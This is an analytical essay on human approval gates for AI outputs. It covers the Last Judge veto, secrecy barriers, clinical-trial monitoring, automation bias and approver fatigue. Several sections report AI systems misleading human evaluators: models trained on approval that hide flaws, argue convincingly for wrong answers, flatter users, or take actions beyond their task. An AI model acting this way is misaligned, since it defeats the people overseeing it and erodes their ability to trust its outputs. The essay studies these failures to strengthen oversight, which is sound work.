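The Arbital article states the rule explicitly. A single human looks at the output and returns 1 or 0, and if she returns 0, no other information may reach the programmers. For example, she might sit in a room with explosives that go off if she answers 0, presumably to destroy her memory of the output along with any notes. The project would have to find a volunteer who would rather die than approve a bad future, and hope that she still felt that way once she was in the room.

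This barrier applies only after a no. After a yes, the AI goes ahead and everyone lives with the result, so there is much less to hide. Neither Yudkowsky's paper nor the Arbital article proposes hiding who the judge is or that she has answered. The programmers would be unlikely to miss the answer anyway, especially given the explosives.

### What ignorance prevents

The main argument for a barrier is that people who see a result they dislike will adjust the AI until they get one they like. They can do this without being dishonest. Suppose the forecast shows a future without religion. A devout programmer suspects a bug and looks for one, and because the program is so complicated, she will probably find one. Her secular colleague sees nothing odd and doesn't look. If the forecast had shown a religious future, he would have looked instead. Each of them fixes only real bugs, but the bugs that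 remain are the ones that produce agreeable results. If neither has seen the forecast, they have to look for bugs everywhere.

A barrier also limits how many people a dangerous output can reach. Arbital warns that a simulated future could contain things that would hack the mind of anyone who looked at it. A less exotic example is an oracle that is asked for a vaccine and also explains how to make the virus spread faster. It is better for one person to read that answer than for forty people to read it. However, if the output manipulates its only reader, nobody else has seen anything that would make them doubt her approval.

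Finally, people can't lobby over content they haven't seen. Arbital compares a project's supporters to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but can agree on how to measure it. Agreeing is easier before the method has produced an answer, or if nobody tells them the answer, because a physicist who learns he was wrong has a reason to attack the method. Similarly, people who knew that a forecast went against them could campaign for a veto. Without that knowledge, they could only ask the judge to be wise, though they could still fight beforehand over who gets the job.

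These arguments are much weaker at a routine gate. A programmer who reviews an AI's plan for her own software wants to tune the result to her taste, and nobody else has a claim to it. She and her colleagues lose a lot if they can't discuss the plan. A barrier makes sense mainly when the output would affect many people who have no say in it, or when knowing the output is itself dangerous.

### What ignorance costs

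The most obvious problem is that nobody can give a second opinion. If the approver misses a disaster, a colleague who would have noticed it never gets the chance. Nobody can appeal a mistaken veto either. Suppose the forecast says that the AI will abolish childhood diseases, and she misreads it as saying that the AI will abolish childhood. A programmer could correct the mistake in a minute, but he doesn't know she has made one.

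The team also learns very little from a refusal. Suppose a design has ten parts, one of which is faulty, and the team has time to rebuild only one part between tries. If the judge could name the faulty part, the team could fix it in one rebuild, but if she says only no, the team has to guess and will need 5.5 rebuilds on average. Yudkowsky's limit of three tries leaves two more after the first refusal, which gives the team a 20% chance of fixing the right part in time.

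Unexplained refusals can also destroy trust in the veto. In Cederborg's example, sensible people disable an off switch because it keeps blocking launches. The example depends on their not knowing why it blocks them. Without an explanation, a team can't tell a jammed switch from a judge with excellent reasons for refusing. The team could rule out a jam without breaching the barrier by sending the judge a harmless test output that she has promised to approve, such as a plan in which the AI does nothing. If no approval comes back, the switch is broken. The test doesn't show whether her judgement is sound.

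The judge also becomes very hard to hold to account. Her colleagues would receive the same kind of answer whether she studied the forecast for a month or tossed a coin. They can't tell whether she refused a future because it was cruel or because it was bad for her family. She may also leave the room knowing what a very intelligent AI expects to happen, which could be worth a lot of money.

### What a single bit gives away

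Even a perfect barrier has to let the judge's yes or no through, and that answer is evidence about the output. Suppose the programmers think there is a 20% chance that the forecast future has no religion. They know that the judge is devout, and they estimate that she would refuse 90% of futures without religion and 10% of other futures. There is then an 18% chance (0.2 × 0.9) that the future has no religion and she refuses it, and an 8% chance (0.8 × 0.1) that it has religion and she refuses it. If she says no, the programmers should raise their estimate that the future has no religion from 20% to about 69% (18 out of 26). If she says yes, they should lower it to about 3%.

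The rest of the team have not seen the forecast, but they now have a good idea of what is in it and which way to push the next version. They inferred this by combining the judge's answer with what they already knew about her. If they knew only that she came from a pool in which one person in ten is devout in this way, while the rest refuse 10% of futures of either kind, a no would raise their estimate from 20% to just 31%. This is a reason to hide the judge's identity, besides protecting her from bribes and threats. But hiding it also prevents anyone outside the selection process from objecting that she is unfit.

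A project could also make the judge's answers less informative by having a machine turn, say, a fifth of her yeses into noes at random, without anyone knowing which. A no from the devout judge would then raise the programmers' estimate to 45% instead of 69%. But this would also reject a fifth of all the futures she approves, which seems far too many. Hiding that she has answered doesn't work for long either, because at a gate the AI waits for a yes, and after enough silence everyone will take the answer to be no.

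Each retry can reveal more about the judge's reasons. A team that hears no will change something and ask again. If it changes one feature and the answer becomes yes, it has probably learned which feature the judge objected to. In principle, twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility among about a million. So a barrier does little without a limit on the number of tries, and Yudkowsky's limit of three would help to keep the judge's reasons private as well as limit her influence.

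### How clinical trials do it

Medical researchers have used a similar barrier since the 1960s. In a typical drug trial, some patients take the drug and others take a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors know who is taking which. But someone has to notice if the drug is killing people, so many trials have a data monitoring committee, a panel of experts who compare the two groups' results while the trial is still running. The committee then advises the sponsor, usually the drug's manufacturer, to continue, change or stop the trial.

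The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends in draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), that generally only the committee and the statisticians who prepare its figures should see results that compare the groups. This applies even if the groups are labelled A and B instead of "drug" and "placebo". The committee can discuss recruitment and dropouts with the sponsor in an open session, but it discusses the comparison in a closed one. If it wants no change, its report can be a single sentence recommending that the trial continue as designed. If it wants a change, it should explain why and release only the data the sponsor needs to decide.

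The FDA worries that people who know how the drug is doing will run the trial or analyse its results differently. A doctor who has heard that the drug works might steer her sickest patients towards the trial or away from it. The FDA also points out that a sponsor who hasn't seen the results can still change the trial in response to outside news without introducing bias. This may be the best argument for a barrier in an AI project too, because programmers who haven't seen the forecast are freer to go on fixing bugs without anyone suspecting them of steering it.

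Even with this barrier, a recommendation to continue suggests to the sponsor that the results are neither spectacular nor disastrous. The committee can also reveal something before it makes a recommendation. As the statistics company Cytel explains in *Regulatory Guidance on Patient-Centric DMC Risk-Benefit Assessments* (2025), committees often receive data on a drug's benefits only if they ask for it, and asking shows the sponsor that the committee is worried about the risks. Cytel recommends supplying the data at every review. An AI project could likewise give its judge the same kinds of files every time and announce her answer at a fixed hour, so that nobody could infer anything from her questions or how long she took.

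### Repeated looks and the LIGHT trial

Early results are dangerous partly because they are often wrong. Suppose researchers are testing a drug that does nothing, and will declare that it works if the difference between the groups is so large that chance alone would produce it only 5% of the time. If they look only once, at the end, they have a 5% chance of being fooled. Looking five times at equal intervals and stopping at the first apparent success raises that chance to about 14%, because the difference drifts up and down by luck as results come in, and each look is another opportunity to catch it at a high point. This is still lower than the 23% chance of at least one false success in five separate trials, because each look includes the data from the earlier ones.

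The usual solution is to set a stricter standard in advance. If the researchers require a difference that chance would produce only about 1.6% of the time at each of the five looks, the overall risk returns to about 5%. Secrecy keeps a lucky early result from people who would like to use it, but it doesn't replace this correction, because a committee that looks five times can be fooled as easily as anyone else.

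The LIGHT trial shows what can happen when such a result gets out. It tested whether Contrave, a weight-loss drug that combines naltrexone and bupropion, was safe for the heart and blood vessels. The trial enrolled 8,910 patients, according to a Brazilian review, *Pharmacologic Treatment of Obesity in adults and its impact on comorbidities* (2024). The researchers planned to wait for a set number of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. When a quarter of these had happened, 59 were in the placebo group and 35 in the Contrave group, so the drug seemed to cut the risk by about 40%. The FDA considered interim results when it approved the drug in September 2014, as *The history of the pharmacotherapy of obesity* recounts, so people outside the committee knew them too.

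In 2015 the sponsor made the favourable figures public while the trial was still going on. At the halfway point, the totals were 102 events for placebo and 90 for Contrave. Subtracting the earlier figures leaves 43 new events in the placebo group and 55 in the Contrave group, so most of the apparent benefit had disappeared. The trial's academic leaders recommended ending it because of the disclosure, and the sponsor agreed, though another review, *Beyond Weight Loss*, attributes the decision to the FDA. When the trial closed, with 64% of the planned events recorded, there had been more non-fatal strokes in the Contrave group, but there was too little data for a firm conclusion, including on whether the early benefit was real.

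The medical example supports having a barrier, but not putting one person alone behind it. A monitoring committee has several members with different kinds of expertise, who can correct each other, and it only advises the sponsor, who makes the final decision. The committee keeps minutes even of its closed sessions, and the FDA may ask for them once the trial is over, so a member who votes carelessly may have to explain herself later. Arbital's volunteer decides alone, and if she says no, she leaves no record to review. A sealed record that outsiders could open once the project had ended or moved on to another design would make her more accountable without helping the programmers tune the version they were working on.

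### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that AI projects need far more outside scrutiny. His essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects that the first company to build one will keep it secret for months while using it to build something stronger. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the AI could be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously.

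Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is an AI with the wrong goals and people in charge who believe it has the right ones, partly because they don't want to believe they have been taking huge risks. If the AI turns out to be trustworthy, the same small group could use it to seize power, or just to protect themselves from blame for their earlier recklessness.

He used to think openness would make things worse by speeding up a race between rivals. He now expects the rivals to race as hard as they can anyway, and to learn the secrets through spying. The Manhattan Project, he notes, managed to hide the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He would still keep the AI's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) secret, since terrorists could use them. But he wants companies to publish what their best systems can do and their arguments for why those systems are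 safe, and to let at least ten thousand outside researchers test them. He estimates this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into looking for problems. The same few people would still make the decisions, but they would hear from many more critics first.

Kokotajlo is writing about a project that hides from the world, whereas the judge hides something from her own project. His point about checking applies even more strongly to her, because he thinks a few dozen people are too few and she is only one. His point about bias applies less, at least if she comes from outside and has no past decisions to defend. She also lacks the kind of power that worries him most, since she can stop the AI but can't give it orders.

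The programmers, however, may well have that power. Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky both fear that decent people who control a very powerful AI will be tempted to misuse it. Yudkowsky would keep them from seeing what they might want to change, while Kokotajlo would let everyone else see what they are doing. A project can't do both with the same piece of information, because its programmers can also see whatever it shows the public.

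It can hide some information and not the rest, though. The case for a barrier concerns the forecast, or whatever else the approver has to judge, and gives no reason to hide how the AI works, how it performed in tests, how the team chose the judge or what her instructions are. A project could publish all of this and still show the forecast to only one person. Outsiders would miss any flaw that shows up only in the forecast, but they could find many others. For example, Cederborg objected that a cruel 1% could take almost everything in Bostrom's imaginary parliament. He needed only the parliament's rules to find this flaw, and Bostrom had made them public.

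Openness may do less to prevent the concentration of power. One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay argues that whoever sets the AI's goals will hold the power regardless. If a company tells the president about its AI, the power moves to the president, and if it tells the public, the government will probably take control. The commenter thinks humanity as a whole can't take part, because nobody has a reliable way to combine the preferences of billions of people. CEV is meant to do this, but if people outside the project can't see what it produces, they have to take the judge's word that it worked.

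## Whether one person can recognise a bad output

If only the approver sees an output, everyone else depends on her ability to recognise a bad one. She may fail because she doesn't understand the output or because she has stopped paying attention. A Last Judge with a year to study one forecast is unlikely to get bored, but she could easily fail to understand it. A programmer approving her two-hundredth command of the day could probably explain most of the commands, but she may not have read the last fifty.

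### Checking what the AI has written

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that human review makes no sense for many of the jobs that police forces now want to give to AI. An older police AI might produce a score, such as the chance that a man will reoffend. Researchers can measure how often such scores are wrong, and the officer who receives one doesn't have to redo the calculation. She adds information the software lacks, for example that the man has just lost his job, and decides what to do.

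A general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots, can read a whole case file and write the assessment that a police officer would otherwise have written. Unless the officer already knows the right assessment, she can't check the AI's version without working it out from the file herself, which is the work the AI was supposed to save her. Relins and Birks therefore call human review of such tasks "conceptually incoherent". They want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers can measure how it performs on particular policing tasks.

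They also warn the officer against judging an assessment by how well argued it is. They cite a study of 19 language models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A human colleague's good reasoning, by contrast, is at least some sign of a good conclusion.

The argument does not account for how much easier it can be to check an answer than to find one. Few people can say offhand which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to give 8,633, but anyone with a pencil can confirm in a minute that 89 and 97 do. The officer may be able to write the assessment herself and still save hours by checking the AI's version instead.

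A finished output is easy to check when it can pass or fail a test that doesn't depend on how it was produced. Software often comes close to meeting this condition. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a code reviewer can look at the exact lines that changed, run tests, read the project's history and hold the change back until she is satisfied. Some police work can be checked this way too. If an AI's summary includes a witness's sighting of a red car and gives the page, the officer can look it up in seconds. But she can't quickly confirm that the summary left nothing important out, because the missing fact could be anywhere in the file. Checking for omissions may therefore be nearly as much work as starting again, although checking what an output does contain is often much easier than producing it.

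An officer who checks only some of the claims in a summary may miss a false one. If one of 40 claims is false, looking up ten at random gives the officer a 25% chance of finding it.

Even software is harder to check than it looks. Relins and Birks mention a 2025 study in which programs that passed their automatic tests were often still unfit for use. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who work with AI coding agents. About half said problems were hard to spot in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code the agents produce.

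However, a veto requires less than a full analysis. An approver can see that a plan would delete all the customer records without knowing the best way to reorganise the database, and one serious fault is enough reason to refuse. Approving a plan is much harder, because she has to be confident that it contains no serious fault, including ones she hasn't thought of. Unfortunately, this makes the policing argument stronger against her approvals, which can let harm through, than against her refusals.

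The closest evidence on how well a careful person judges a single output may come from scientific peer review, where an expert examines one manuscript without rushing through a queue of prompts. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters inserted, and training helped little. Reviewers of the same manuscript also agreed only weakly with each other.

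A Last Judge would presumably try harder than a reviewer who has other work to do, and a scientific error can be much harder to notice than a forecast of human extinction. But suppose she has a 30% chance of noticing any one serious flaw, independently of the others. Her chance of noticing at least one flaw and refusing is then 83% if a forecast contains five, but only 30% if it contains one. She is therefore more useful against an AI that has gone badly wrong than against one that is nearly right.

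### Schulman's quiz

An approver who doesn't understand an output could refuse to approve it until she does. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman (2023) suggested building this rule into AI systems. He worried that AI-run companies could come to decide things so fast that people lose control, even if the AIs do what their makers intend. He proposed that an AI should ask a human before doing anything consequential, such as making a large payment or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just press "OK", so the AI might have to teach her the background and then quiz her.

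Schulman called his own idea deeply flawed. Companies would want to drop the rule because it slows everything down. He was more worried that regulators would extend it to protect jobs. He gave the example of the New York subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. If every profession did the same, people would lose many of the benefits of AI.

The quiz also has a problem that he didn't discuss. If the AI writes the quiz, passing it shows only that the person understood what the AI told her. Suppose the AI falsely tells a manager that a cashier has been stealing. The manager can learn the evidence, weigh the consequences of a dismissal, answer every question correctly, and still fire the cashier for something she didn't do.

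Jarmak suggests a check that relies less on the AI's account. Before approving an action, the reviewer predicts which systems it will affect, explains how to undo it and finds the evidence for the AI's claims. Someone then compares her answers with what happens. This would show whether she understands the action itself, and not only the AI's explanation of it, and the results would accumulate over many approvals.

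Time is the main obstacle at a routine gate. A five-minute quiz on each of 100 commands would take more than eight hours, so Schulman would reserve it for consequential actions. A Last Judge has enough time, but nobody can compare her predictions with what happens until it is too late to refuse. Passing the quiz could show that she understands the forecast, but not that the forecast is true.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

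An approver who can understand an output may still let a bad one through because of automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes in this bias the tendency to discount information that contradicts the machine. A pilot might overlook a fault because no alarm went off, or follow an automatic instruction that her other instruments contradict. Researchers have observed both mistakes with older automated systems, and there is evidence of automation bias with AI too, including in medical diagnosis. The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether the person has to answer for the result.

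People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare, whether or not they trust a machine. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had volunteers look for targets in a simulated baggage check. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts that the share of targets they missed rose fourfold when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%.

Experts at work show a similar effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of these images showed cancer, but the radiologists read so many others that only about 1% of all their cases did. They missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 images in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers, and missed only 12% of the cancers. All six found seven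 of the 15 cancers that the group had missed at work.

The radiologists also knew that the second session was an experiment, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But people would presumably try harder for patients they believe are real, and the radiologists missed more of those patients' cancers. They raised slightly fewer false alarms at work (20% of healthy cases against 27% in the laboratory), though this difference could be due to chance. This pattern suggests that people who rarely see a target demand stronger evidence before they report one.

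The effect makes a veto's benefit harder to calculate, because an approver's error rate may depend on how many of the outputs are harmful. Suppose an AI improves and the harmful share of its outputs falls from 50% to 1%, but the share of harmful outputs its approver lets through rises from 12% to 30%, as the radiologists' miss rate did. Out of 1,000 outputs, she now releases three harmful ones instead of 60. The improvement is still well worth having, but she would have released only about one if her error rate had stayed at 12%.

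An approver may also be good at catching common dangers and bad at catching unusual ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An approver who often sees dangerous commands may therefore still miss the rare kinds. If nine in ten dangerous commands delete files, she may get good at noticing deletions and overlook a command that publishes a password.

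Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. People may give up searching sooner, or get so used to pressing the "nothing here" button that they press it before they have finished looking. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to wandering attention.

Whatever its cause, the low-prevalence effect is hard to reduce. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed, including making people wait before they answered and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. A compulsory pause before the "approve" button may therefore help less than one would hope. However, this evidence comes from searching images, so the exact numbers probably don't carry over to reading a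 plan.

A Last Judge sees only one output, so a long run of good ones can't make her less vigilant. But a forecast of humanity's future might be thousands of pages long, with a single terrible outcome described late in the text. By then her attention could have lapsed, as a baggage screener's can after many harmless suitcases.

### People approving an AI agent's actions

Recent experiments have directly tested people supervising AI agents. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and spending. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its tasks. The other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

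One group of 34 people, who had to decide on every action, approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the extra ones (96 of 238). Their approvals of extra actions weren't always careless. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would be glad of, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

A second group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the extra actions that the assistant asked them about. This would be surprising if too many prompts were the only cause of bad approvals, because these people saw about 11 prompts each, while the first group saw 18 and approved fewer extras. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the rule-writers saw only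 the kinds of action they had not already settled, and Yan recruited some of them later. Eighteen prompts are also too few to wear most people out. But the result suggests that reducing the number of prompts won't by itself make people more careful with those that remain.

The last column of this table uses the error rates from these studies to show how much an approval should reassure anyone. It gives the number by which an approval multiplies the odds that something is bad, so a lower number means a better filter. The number was 0.11 for the approver in the earlier worked example, who was right 90% of the time.

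| People deciding | Bad cases stopped | Good cases stopped | Effect of a yes on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in the laboratory (Evans and colleagues) | 88% | 27% | × 0.16 |
| Radiologists at work (Evans and colleagues) | 70% | 20% | × 0.38 |
| People asked about every action (Yan) | 60% | 6% | × 0.43 |
| Testers of Claude Code (Anthropic) | 14% | 3% | × 0.89 |

The 3% in the last row is again the refusal rate of Claude Code's ordinary users. The comparison is rough, because a cancer, an unwanted lounge pass and a dangerous command are very different things to miss, but the testers did so much worse than the others that their result needs some explanation.

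They may have done worse partly because the screen gave them less information. The people in Yan's study read a plain description of each action, including the data, person or amount involved, whereas coding agents often show only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that problems with human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user was letting the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, an agent may ask to run a file called setup.py, which sounds routine, but the file can contain any instructions, so even reading the prompt carefully won't tell the user what the file will do.

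People who review an AI's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers said they often did this for at least one type of action. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving AI agents, compared with 43% among those who knew of none. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. The survey relied on self-reports, and developers who know about the risks may be more honest about their habits.

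The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that users still see, and many users have given permission in advance. Anthropic reports that in June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the AI run some commands without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the paper by Mitchell and colleagues that linked repeated prompts to approval fatigue, argues that the harm lasts beyond a single session because "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who approves an AI's work instead of doing her own gets less practice, so she slowly loses the skill she needs to notice its mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony of automation in 1983. As a machine improves, its operator gets less practice but still has to take over in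 the rare, difficult cases it can't handle.

Mitchell and colleagues present no new experiments, and some of their evidence is people's own accounts of losing concentration. They answer the objection that users will adapt, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine only returns results for people to judge, while people using an agent have to authorise actions in the middle of a long task. They recommend that approvers regularly do the work without AI and write down their own decision before seeing the AI's. One decision can't wear down a Last Judge's skills in this way, but years of preparing for it with an AI tutor might.

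### What an approval rate can't show

A 97% approval rate doesn't show whether people are reading the prompts. Suppose that 1% of the prompts are harmful. An approver who studies each prompt, stops every harmful one and wrongly stops 2% of the harmless ones would approve about 97% of them. So would an approver who reads nothing and presses "approve" 97% of the time at random. A perfect approver would approve 99%, so treating a high approval rate as a sign of carelessness would rank her below both.

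A rising approval rate is just as hard to interpret. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviewing period to 36.8% in the second, and reviewers wrote 22% fewer comments per review by the end. The researchers think habit is the most likely explanation, partly because approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. But if the AI's code was improving, good reviewers would also have approved more of it and found less to comment on. The study did not directly measure the code's quality, so it can't rule out this explanation.

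Software that learns from its users' approvals can misread them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that people's scrutiny varied with their trust in the agent, the importance of the task and the time they had. Someone who approves the same command ten times may trust it, or may be tired and in a hurry. The researchers advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

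To find out whether an approver is paying attention, testers need to know which outputs she should refuse. The simplest way is to plant some. Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors canaries and suggest giving an approver who misses them a break, a different task or more training. Airports do something similar. Becker and colleagues write that many countries require software that projects a fake gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener finds it, the software tells her at once that it was a test. Testers can do this safely with AI agents too, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands.

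A test with only a few planted errors gives a rough estimate of how often an approver catches bad outputs. If she catches 18 out of 20, the best estimate of her catch rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%. To show with reasonable confidence that she misses fewer than 1%, testers would need to plant about 300 errors and see her catch them all. They should also measure how often she refuses harmless outputs, because she could pass the test by refusing everything.

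Planted errors can improve an approver's attention as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. The students found more Ts when the researchers added 50 practice displays with feedback, many or all of which contained a T. Further experiments suggested that the practice worked because it made targets seem more common, and that it helped mainly with targets resembling the planted ones. Planting only file deletions may therefore mainly improve an approver's ability to catch file deletions. An approver's score may also drop if testers stop planting errors, because harmful outputs will seem rare again.

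A project could test candidates for Last Judge in the same way, using invented forecasts with a disaster hidden in the middle. This would eliminate those who skim, but it would not show how the others would respond to a future the programmers couldn't have imagined, and the project needs a Last Judge for such futures.

### When a gate gives real control

Many official policies assume that a human reviewer can do her job. In 2022 the policy researcher Ben Green compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people actually work with computers. According to Jarmak's summary, Green found that people generally can't do what these policies ask of them. Green would require an institution to justify using an automated system and to show that its reviewers can do the job it gives them. Otherwise a reviewer's name can make a decision look legitimate without making it any safer,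 and she may be blamed for something she had no real way to prevent.

Green's conclusion is about the tasks the policies required of people, and some approvals involve easier ones. A programmer who looks at a ten-line change and runs the tests is far more likely to recognise a bad output than an official who must judge whether a complicated benefits calculation was fair.

Jarmak uses four conditions for effective oversight that the researcher Sarah Sterz and her colleagues proposed in 2024. The approver needs causal power, which means that her veto stops the action. She needs epistemic access, which means that she can get the necessary information before the action takes effect. She needs self-control, so that she can use her own judgement instead of giving in to a default answer or an impossible queue. She also needs fitting intentions, which means that she wants to catch the danger and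 is ready to do so. An employer who pays her by the number of outputs she clears would undermine this last condition.

Nobody has shown experimentally that these four conditions are enough. An approver could meet them all and still miss 30% of the harmful outputs, so a project should also test her with planted errors. But if any condition fails, her approval offers little protection, however well she scores on that test.

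An approver's causal power to block outputs can fail without anyone noticing. Jarmak built an approval queue for her own AI agents and later found that scripts could bypass it when some of its components were missing. Another safeguard was supposed to block code changes until someone had reproduced the bug they were meant to fix, but it blocked nothing when a program it relied on wasn't installed. A gate should keep outputs waiting when something goes wrong, but these let them through. A project can test for such failures by having the approver refuse a harmless test output and checking that it stays blocked, even when parts of the system are broken.

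At a routine gate, designers can often improve epistemic access fairly easily, for example by showing which files a command will change. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely than others to approve destructive commands without close review, perhaps because they had something concrete to look at. Self-control is harder to protect when an agent asks for permission hundreds of times a day. A Last Judge, by contrast, can take as long as she likes, but her epistemic access is limited because nearly everything she knows about the forecast comes from the AI that made it.

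An approver's good record with one kind of decision is also weak evidence of how well they will make another. Jarmak wants teams to keep a separate record for each kind of action, because hundreds of successful service restarts don't show that an AI can safely change the passwords. The same applies to the person approving the AI's actions. If a project chose its Last Judge because she had been excellent at reviewing code, her record would show that she could read carefully, but almost nothing about whether she could recognise a bad future.

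## How the AI's incentives bear on its approver

Developers often train an AI by rewarding the outputs that people approve of, and the mistakes that remain after such training tend to be the ones people overlook. An approver's past performance may therefore be a poor guide to how well she will catch the AI's later mistakes. By contrast, testing a radiologist on 100 old mammograms gives a fair idea of how she will do on the next 100, because tumours don't change according to what radiologists miss.

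It matters whether an approver only checks an AI's output or also shapes the AI. A company might train an AI to write code that passes automatic tests, and then have an approver review the results. Her judgments played no part in the training, so the AI's errors aren't shaped by what she overlooks. If the company also trains the AI on her verdicts, its outputs gradually adapt to her, including to what she doesn't notice.

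### Training on approval

Suppose an AI writes 100 plans. Ten are good, 81 have a flaw the approver notices, and nine have a flaw she misses. She approves 19 plans, and nine of them (47%) are flawed. She is still a useful filter because she stops 90% of the flawed plans.

The developers now train the AI to write more plans of the kinds she approved and fewer of the kinds she refused. If this works perfectly and keeps the approved kinds in the same proportions, the next 100 plans will include about 53 good ones, up from ten, and 47 with flaws she misses. She will approve all 100, so her rate of false approvals will rise from 10% to 100%. Her veto then adds nothing, because the training has already used all the information her judgement could provide.

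The proportions may also change. If hiding a flaw is easier for the AI than avoiding one, training on approval will favour hidden flaws, and more than 47% of the plans may be bad. If good plans are easier to write, the share of bad plans will be lower. This can happen without any wish to deceive her, because training rewards a plan with a hidden flaw as much as a plan with no flaw.

Developers can get a milder version of the effect without any training. They might have the AI draft 20 plans and show the approver the one that a program predicts she will like best, or try several AIs and keep the one with the highest approval rate. The Last Judge's programmers would do something similar if they redesigned their AI after every veto.

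Testing an approver with planted errors can make her look better than she is. Testers plant the errors they can think of, while training the AI on her verdicts leaves it making the kinds of errors she has already missed. She might catch 18 of 20 planted errors and none of the AI's own. A project can reduce this problem by having some people give feedback for training and others approve the results, but this helps only to the extent that the two groups miss different errors.

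### An experiment on human feedback and its critics

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this effect on real people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, developers collect people's ratings of an AI's answers, train a second model to predict the ratings, and then train the AI to score well with that model. Wen and colleagues used two small language models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote short programs. For the programming task, they replaced the rating model with a simple rule that rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

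They then paid 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. After the training, people's approval rates rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the question task, and the share of wrong programs rose from 30% to 48%. The students don't seem to have become lazier, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540).

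After training, the model's wrong answers were more convincing. Before, it sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. Now its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on running their own tests, and the programs often passed them all.

Later work casts doubt on how much of this would arise from ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the question task had given the model almost no chance to succeed honestly. The program that scored its answers was never given the passage. The model was given only the beginning, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to find the answer. In those cases it could only guess and make the guess sound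 good. When they repeated the original training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both programs the whole passage, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. This time training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall as its score rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests on people.

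They also write that training on human approval can reward misleading people, and that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

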